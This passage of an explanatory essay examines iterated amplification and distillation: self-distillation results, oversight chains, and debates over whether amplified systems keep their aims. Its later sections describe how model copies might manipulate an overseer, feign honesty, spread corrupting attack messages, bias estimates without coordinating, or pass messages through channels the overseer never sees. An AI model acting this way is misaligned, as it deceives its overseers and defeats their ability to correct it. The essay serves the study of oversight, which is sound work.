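Several groups have trained language models in loops of this kind since 2025, usually without a person playing H. Deep Cogito's *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025) announced open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and described the training as iterated distillation and amplification. The company amplifies a model with extra computation, such as reasoning at length, checking answers or sampling several responses, then trains the model to reach the improved result with less computation. *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025) claimed that the company's largest model outperformed DeepSeek R1, an open reasoning model, with reasoning chains 60% shorter than those of R1's updated version.

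It is hard to tell how much of this came from the loop, because the company compared its models with those of other developers rather than with the same models trained another way. The European Open Source AI Index found no training code or peer-reviewed paper for a later version from October 2025, so outsiders cannot easily repeat the work.

*General Decision Models* (2026) describes a direct form of distillation. A model reasons at length about a question with fixed options and assigns a probability to each one. It then learns to give the same probabilities in the first token of its answer, without any reasoning.

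*Simplify, Agree, Distill* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to amplification by having the model write easier questions. When Qwen3-4B, a small open model, gives inconsistent answers to a mathematics problem, it writes up to three simpler related problems and tries each one eight times. It keeps up to two of those it answered the same way at least six times. For a problem about the sum of the fifth powers of three cosines, for example, it wrote one problem about the sum of the cosines and another about the sum of their squares.

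The original model then acts as a teacher. It sees the hard problem and the worked solutions to the easier ones, while a student copy sees only the hard problem. The student attempts the problem, and training moves its probability for each token towards the teacher's, with nobody supplying a correct answer at any stage.

A vote among the model's attempts would have been a poor substitute on the hard problems. For 28% of the 9,218 problems on which the model was unsure, no answer appeared in at least half of its attempts. For the rest, the most common answer was wrong 31% of the time.

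| Average accuracy on five mathematics tests (%) | Before training | Teacher sees correct solutions | Teacher sees easier problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, answering directly | 41.0 | 46.3 | 54.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, answering directly | 43.6 | 52.0 | 66.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning first | 74.9 | 76.2 | 77.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning first | 76.1 | 78.0 | 79.2 |

The gains over the untrained models are large when the models answer directly. The comparison between the two teachers is not quite fair, because the scores in the middle column come from an earlier paper that stopped the student's attempts after 1,024 tokens, often before it reached an answer, while Chen and colleagues allowed 4,096. They report that easier problems still gave the largest gains when they matched the training methods. On Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model, the two kinds of teacher did about equally well.

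The researchers also found that seeing the easier problems did not make the teacher solve the hard problem more often. In the usual account of the loop, M improves because Amp(M) gives better answers than M does. Here the student improved even though its teacher answered no better, perhaps because the worked solutions still helped the teacher judge individual steps. The experiment ran for only one round, with the original model as the teacher throughout, so it did not test whether the gains would continue if the improved model became the next teacher.

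### Doubts about self-distillation

A model that learns from a better-informed copy of itself may improve on its training problems without improving on new ones. In *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained three models to write programs, using a copy of each model as a teacher that saw a successful solution and any error messages. This method raised scores on the training problems by 18 to 23 points but lowered scores on new problems by 0.5 to 9.9 points. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards programs that pass their tests, raised scores on the new problems by 2.6 to 4.9 points.

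In mathematics, Adhinarta and colleagues found that showing the teacher a correct solution hardly changed its probabilities. Most of the benefit came from using a teacher in its slower reasoning mode to train a student that answered directly, which still distills extra computation into the student. The reasoning mode cannot explain the largest gains that Chen and colleagues report, because their teacher did not use it in those experiments. Their models also improved on competition problems outside the training set.

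*Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) identifies another risk. A teacher model that is given the solution does not need to express doubt, so the student learns to stop expressing it. But the student is not given the solution, and without words such as "wait" or "perhaps" it may commit to a wrong idea too early. M could learn to do the same from Amp(M), since H writes the final answer after reading replies that M will not have.

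Developers can filter out some of the wrong answers in the training data. In *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026), a model checks its own solutions in three stages, with repeated checks at each, and trains only on those that pass every check. If there are three checks per stage and the checks are independent, a correct solution that passes each check 95% of the time has a 63% chance of passing all nine, while a wrong solution that passes each check 30% of the time would almost never pass them all. But if the model has a mistaken belief about the subject, the same wrong solution could pass all nine.

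If the correct answers are known, developers can use them to decide when the model needs help. *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a model sub-questions for problems it repeatedly gets wrong, then trains it to produce the resulting solutions from the original problem alone. This is very similar to distilling Amp(M), except that an answer key replaces H's judgement.

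Other researchers train a model to run the session well rather than to answer without it. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) describes training two models with 27 billion parameters on 2,479 example dialogues to pass each successive task to another call. This approach still requires the extra calls but avoids the losses of distillation.

### Use in frontier laboratories

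These projects mostly aim to make models more capable, whereas Christiano and Hubinger also wanted a way for people to supervise them. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, state that there is no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production. Such protocols, which include amplification and debate, are meant to let people supervise systems that may be better than they are at the task. Some laboratories may use these methods without disclosing it. Deep Cogito's loop is not a counterexample to their statement, because the company does not describe anyone using the loop to supervise the model.

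Something less formal does seem to happen at OpenAI. Bodkin and colleagues quote a pseudonymous researcher there who says that staff have little choice but to ask one copy of Astra, the company's flagship model, to read the output of another. A person then uses a copy of M to review M's work, much as in Hubinger's inspections. But the researcher describes this as a way to cope with more output than staff can read, not as a test that a model has to pass before its training continues.

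## Whether the amplified system keeps the aims of its parts

Developers who use Amp(M) to train or inspect M rely on the claim that if H is trying to help the person who asked the question, and every copy of M is trying to help H, then the whole system is trying to help too. This is separate from the claim that Amp(M) is more capable than M. Amp(M) could answer harder questions than M while working towards something nobody wanted, or it could keep its good aims and be no more capable. Honest mistakes don't count against the claim about aims. A copy that gets the solubility of salt wrong may still be trying to help, but not if it gave the wrong figure to steer H towards a particular answer.

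Christiano wants to preserve an attitude he calls corrigibility. In *universality and security amplification*, he describes corrigible agents as honest and cooperative, and says they help a group notice and correct its mistakes. His hope has the form of a proof by induction. If H and the copies of M are corrigible, Amp(M) should be too. Training should then pass the attitude on to the next M, and the same argument applies in the next round.

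Accuracy tests can't show whether these steps hold, because a system that does well on questions with known answers could still push people towards one side on questions whose answers aren't known. Most arguments on both sides of the debate therefore rely on thought experiments.

### Helpful parts and a harmful whole

Yudkowsky's 2018 critique begins with the step from M to Amp(M). It borrows the philosopher John Searle's example of a person who knows no Chinese and sits in a room following written rules for manipulating symbols. The room as a whole holds a conversation in Chinese that the person doesn't understand. Yudkowsky points out that this person can't express a taste in food when the room orders from a restaurant. In the same way, if good people operate a Turing machine by hand, their goodness doesn't affect what the program does. Letting them break the rules wouldn't help, because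 they couldn't tell when to break them.

The proofs about HCH involve people in just this position, so if the program they run designs a weapon, nobody in the chain knows.

Christiano replied that he had never argued that a system is aligned whenever its parts are. In his view, a system becomes harmful when some process inside it searches for ways to achieve a harmful result. He wants to start with weak agents that contain no such process, combine them in a way that adds ability without creating one, and repeat. He agreed that well-meaning agents could still carry out a harmful search together, and that amplification would then have solved nothing.

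This makes the claim much narrower, because H needs to split questions safely as well as have good intentions. *universality and security amplification* shows how easily H could fail. H asks one copy "What does the user want?" and then asks another which behaviour is best according to those values. If the first reply is slightly wrong, the second copy will look for whatever best serves the wrong values, even though both questions look innocent. Suppose the first copy reports that a city's residents want the shortest average journey. The second might recommend closing every stop in the outer suburbs, which would shorten the average by excluding the people with the longest journeys.

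Christiano concludes that H has to understand which kinds of search cause trouble, because being sensible isn't enough. He was counting on further theoretical progress so that he could explain this to H.

### Work that no copy understands

Yudkowsky also doubted that short-lived agents could do advanced work while understanding it well enough to control it. He imagined agents that each run for a day, start out knowing only basic arithmetic, and can learn algebra by the evening. He asked how they could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method for training neural networks that relies on calculus. They might do it by jointly running an intelligent program that none of them understands, but then none of them could tell whether the program was using the method for good or evil.

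This resembles Christiano's own example of writing a textbook on general relativity, but Yudkowsky is mainly concerned with aims. He thinks an agent's good intentions can guide only the things it understands.

Christiano saw this as a disagreement about whether people can split up difficult thinking, and suggested settling it by finding simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky expected different results. Ought's relay experiment later that year gave some support to doubts about splitting up difficult thinking. It did not test whether a system keeps the aims of its parts, because the players all had the same aim of solving the puzzle.

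A copy of a current model already knows calculus, so Yudkowsky's example is out of date as stated. But H may now direct copies of M through a long mathematical argument that H can't follow. H's good intentions then have little influence on the details, and the result depends mostly on M's intentions.

Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo was a misleading analogy for amplification because the rules of Go provide an outside standard. He gave the example of a network that chooses slightly better moves when it runs for longer. Training it to start from its own later state would not improve its play forever, and without an outside score, nothing would show when the improvement stopped. Christiano accepted that amplification can do no better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He didn't consider this a serious objection because he expected people to reach good enough answers eventually.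 His reply depends on trusting the person's judgement over a very long time, or over a very large tree of short sessions.

### Small departures, repeated

Yudkowsky was most interested in the idea of imitating people exactly, since an exact imitation of a trustworthy person would be equally trustworthy. An exact imitation of an honest programmer, for example, would not write a program that solves a Rubik's Cube but also secretly makes the computer's memory emit phone signals. This would avoid what he calls the "X-and-only-X" problem. It is easy to check that a program solves the cube, but much harder to check that it does nothing else.

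Imitations of a person are imperfect, and how far they can be trusted depends on how they differ from the original. Yudkowsky would mostly trust an imitation of Christiano that differed only in having an IQ five points lower. He would not trust one that merely seemed human to human judges, because it could have any harmful feature the judges can't detect. Each new M also learns from an Amp(M) that contains imperfect imitations, so the problem could grow with each round.

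Imitating the person exactly might also require a system more capable than the person. To imitate a pocket calculator exactly, someone would need all of the calculator's abilities in addition to their own. Yudkowsky worried that developers would therefore need a powerful system they could already trust before they could begin.

Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was unrealistic, but said his plan didn't depend on it. He hoped instead that a smarter overseer with some insight into M's reasoning could recognise when M had chosen an action for its hidden effects. He also wanted methods for finding situations in which M would behave badly. He said he would largely give up hope for his approach if either proved impossible. He expected the imitations to make many mistakes, and wanted to ensure that a less capable one would still not be harmful.

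The disagreement is partly about whether departures from M's aims build up or whether later rounds correct them. Suppose each round has a 99.9% chance of preserving M's aims. If nothing corrects the failures, the aims have a 99% chance of surviving ten rounds but only a 37% chance of surviving a thousand. If checks repair nine out of ten failures, the chance of surviving a thousand rounds rises to about 90%. But a failure could also make Amp(M) less willing to look for failures, which would weaken the checks when people needed them.

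Fewer rounds leave fewer chances for failure, but each overseer has to judge a system much stronger than itself. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) estimates the chance of success for a chain of overseers and calculates how many levels the chain should have. In its numerical examples, the chain succeeds less than 52% of the time when the final system is 400 Elo points stronger than the first overseer. In a game with ordinary Elo ratings, a player with that advantage is expected to score about 91% of the points. These estimates cover one system supervising another, so they apply to the checks between rounds, not to what happens when H combines replies.

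### Aims that depend on power and context

In *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong questions whether "preserving alignment" is the right goal. He argues that nearly every system is safe only for certain tasks and at certain levels of power. A spam filter, for example, may be safe only because it can't influence who sends or receives messages. Amplification gives a system harder tasks and more options, so people need to know that the amplified system will behave well with its new powers, not just on the old tasks.

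A reader of a later post by Armstrong gave the example of an AI that uses one watt and needs ten times as much power after every round of improvement. Nobody checking the first few versions would see a problem, but after ten rounds the AI would need 10 gigawatts.

A copy may also need to know the purpose of its task to do it well. Armstrong asks whether an AI should run over a pigeon while driving someone to an important meeting. The answer depends on how urgent the meeting is and whether the pigeon is the last of its species. Telling every copy the full context would remove much of the benefit of splitting the work. To write instructions that covered every trade-off, people would already need to have solved most of the alignment problem.

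Armstrong compares H to a king whose ministers provide all his summaries and forecasts. The ministers could control the king by coordinating their lies, but they could also do it without lying or coordinating. If every copy prefers the same transit design, each can report that 55% of passengers will have faster journeys and leave out that the other 45% will have slower ones. H's own values are also partly undefined, so a different choice of true facts could lead H to a different view of what matters.

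Training could make this worse. Suppose H asks several copies for a plan and stops as soon as one produces a plan H likes. M learns to produce plans that H accepts quickly, and after a few rounds it may learn to manipulate H. If H looks for signs of dishonesty, training may favour copies that only appear honest. H could also cause the problem. If H distrusts the people who will play H in later rounds, H might ask copies for ways to manipulate them, and M would learn to do that too.

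One reader of Armstrong's post replied that Christiano wants M to learn corrigibility, which may be easier to learn and more tolerant of errors than a full set of human values. A model that is slightly bad at being helpful might still let people correct it, whereas one with slightly wrong values might resist. The reader also warned that this advantage might not be real, and that the plan fails if H isn't trying to be helpful. Another reader added that HCH splits work into questions people can understand, so they could inspect it and find the source of a bad decision. This becomes harder once distillation has compressed many questions into one answer.

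The reply about corrigibility is a reasonable answer to the problem of undefined values, since a helpful copy can ask H what to do when it is unsure. It is a much weaker answer to the problem of training that rewards copies for pleasing H. That problem is clearest when M learns from approval, but it can also occur with imitation if H's final answer is just the first plan H liked.

Christiano later told Armstrong that an aligned system must also judge its successor in a way that preserves alignment, including the successor's ability to judge the system after that. This definition carries over from one round to the next, but it requires the first H to know how an early M would judge much more powerful systems that don't exist yet.

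### A tree made only of people

Hubinger is more optimistic about HCH, the limit of repeated imitation, because it consists only of people and developers can control what those people do. He hopes all of the system's effort towards a goal would then come from people with acceptable aims.

He mentions two ways this could fail. The people might follow a harmful policy, by accident or on purpose, or memetic selection might occur, in which ideas spread because they are good at spreading. Suppose each person asks ten others for an argument and passes on the most convincing one. After five levels, the surviving argument is the most convincing of 100,000. Together, the people have searched thoroughly for a manipulative argument, even though none of them meant to.

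Hubinger suggested in a separate discussion that people could be safe if their instructions told them not to do things like run arbitrary Turing machines. Yet the proofs that HCH can solve very hard problems have people run such machines. A reader objected that an HCH whose members answer only simple arithmetic questions would also be safe, so a claim about safety means little unless it also states how capable the system is. Hubinger agreed, and said he thought a carefully instructed HCH was more likely to be too weak than to have bad aims. Another objection was that human societies, which also consist of people, often do things that no intelligent member would choose.

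These arguments apply only to a tree of people, not to the mixed tree of people and models that results when M learns from approval.

### Messages that corrupt a copy

Even a tree of trustworthy people could fail if one of them received the wrong message. *universality and security amplification* defines an attack as a sequence of messages that makes an agent stop cooperating, such as a clever argument for sabotaging the group. Voting protects against a copy that fails by chance, but not against an argument like this, because an argument that corrupts one copy of a person will corrupt every other copy that reads it.

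William Saunders, an alignment researcher, explains in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* that a corrupted copy could pass the attack that corrupted it on to others. A copy might find the attack on a web page and include it in a reply, and whoever reads that reply might include it in their own. The danger grows with the number of copies. If one text in 10,000 contains an attack and the copies read 10,000 texts chosen at random, the chance that at least one copy encounters an attack is 63%.

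Christiano uses the term "security amplification" for making a group harder to attack than its members. He proposes splitting every question until each piece is too simple to contain an attack. If the simplest attack on one person is more complex than these pieces, an attacker needs an even more complex one to corrupt the group.

To measure complexity, he imagines choosing questions at random by a fixed procedure. If the procedure produces question Q with probability µ(Q), the complexity of Q is

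k(Q) = −log µ(Q),

so common questions are simple and rare ones are complex. Half of the time, the procedure first picks some other question and then chooses one of its sub-questions. "When did it happen?" could come from a question about the causes of the Great Depression or one about the consequences of the Spanish flu, so it is more likely to turn up than either.

If every question has N sub-questions, a sub-question counts as simpler than the original if nobody who saw only the sub-question could guess the original with probability above 1/(2N). For N = 16, this limit is 1/32, so the sub-question has to leave out about five bits of information. Christiano treats this definition as a starting point and expects someone to find a better one.

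Christiano also estimates how many questions people could check for attacks. A person who wrote one question every thirty seconds would produce about 200,000 in a working year, and ten people would produce 2 million. He thinks that if they concentrated on suspicious questions, they would find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as by choosing at random. Testing the equivalent of 100 million random questions therefore seems practical. He feels fairly safe assuming that 100 million questions contain no attack, but fairly unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰.

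### What a limit on reading costs

These numbers allow very little text. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸ possible two-word messages and about 10²⁸ possible seven-word messages. Ordinary English is more predictable than arbitrary strings of words, so Saunders estimates that the range from 10⁸ to 10³⁰ corresponds to about 10 to 38 words. The limit applies to the questions and replies H reads, but H can pass on a longer text without reading it. At the lower end, H could read "Design A costs less but serves the hospital badly" but not the reasons for it.

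People would lose some abilities under this rule. Translators often choose a word because of another word much later in the sentence, which they couldn't do if nobody saw the whole sentence. Christiano accepts that translation would get worse, and that the system might eventually know no French and have to recommend a dictionary. He hopes it could make up for these losses by learning to use outside information safely, including help from human experts.

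Some tasks might still be possible if they are done differently. Christiano tried a game in which two debaters argued about what an image showed, using increasingly simple claims. One might say that the image shows a cat because it has pointy ears, and then describe the lines that form an ear. If they still disagreed, the judge could look at a single pixel. After three rounds, Christiano believed that the honest side could win quite easily and that amplification could therefore classify images, although this method is nothing like the way people recognise a cat.

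Saunders notes that if H can receive only a fixed set of short messages, a table of H's answers to them could replace H. Anyone who doubts that repeated look-ups in such a table could do a task should doubt that this version of amplification could. H could no longer rely on common sense about a whole situation, so people would have to work out explicit methods of reasoning in advance. Saunders also warns against assuming that one system has the advantages of two different ones. An H who reads whole documents is easier to imagine and build, but Christiano was more confident that a restricted H could remain secure.

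Hubinger doubted that a restricted H could do very much. Christiano had hoped that meta-execution would provide this security, but he later wrote that it can't do so on its own, though he still thought the basic approach was plausible. The limit also doesn't prevent harmful combinations of harmless questions, because each question can be as short as "What does the user want?"

### Copies that mislead on purpose

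If M is trying to mislead H, the original claim no longer applies, because the parts don't have good aims to begin with. H may not know this, and asking more copies gives little protection, because if M misleads people on a subject, all its copies will probably do so, just as they share honest mistakes.

The copies can bias H's answer without communicating. Suppose H estimates the benefit of a transit design by multiplying the number of passengers, their trips per year, the minutes saved per trip, and the value of a minute. If a different copy supplies each number and makes it 10% too high, the estimate is 46% too high, even though no single reply looks suspicious. Keeping the copies apart makes it harder for them to maintain a complicated lie, but they can all favor the same design without coordinating.

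ARC, the Alignment Research Center, similarly argues that splitting a neural network into simple, harmless pieces isn't enough, because the pieces could still produce a harmful result together. The pieces must also be unable to coordinate, and ARC suggests looking for pieces that are both simple and independent. Copies of M can have separate contexts, but they can't be fully independent because they share the same weights.

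Separate contexts also isolate copies only if the copies have no other way to exchange messages, so whoever builds Amp(M) has to look for channels that H doesn't control. Christiano's universal scheme includes such a channel by design, a shared memory where copies can leave messages that H never sees.
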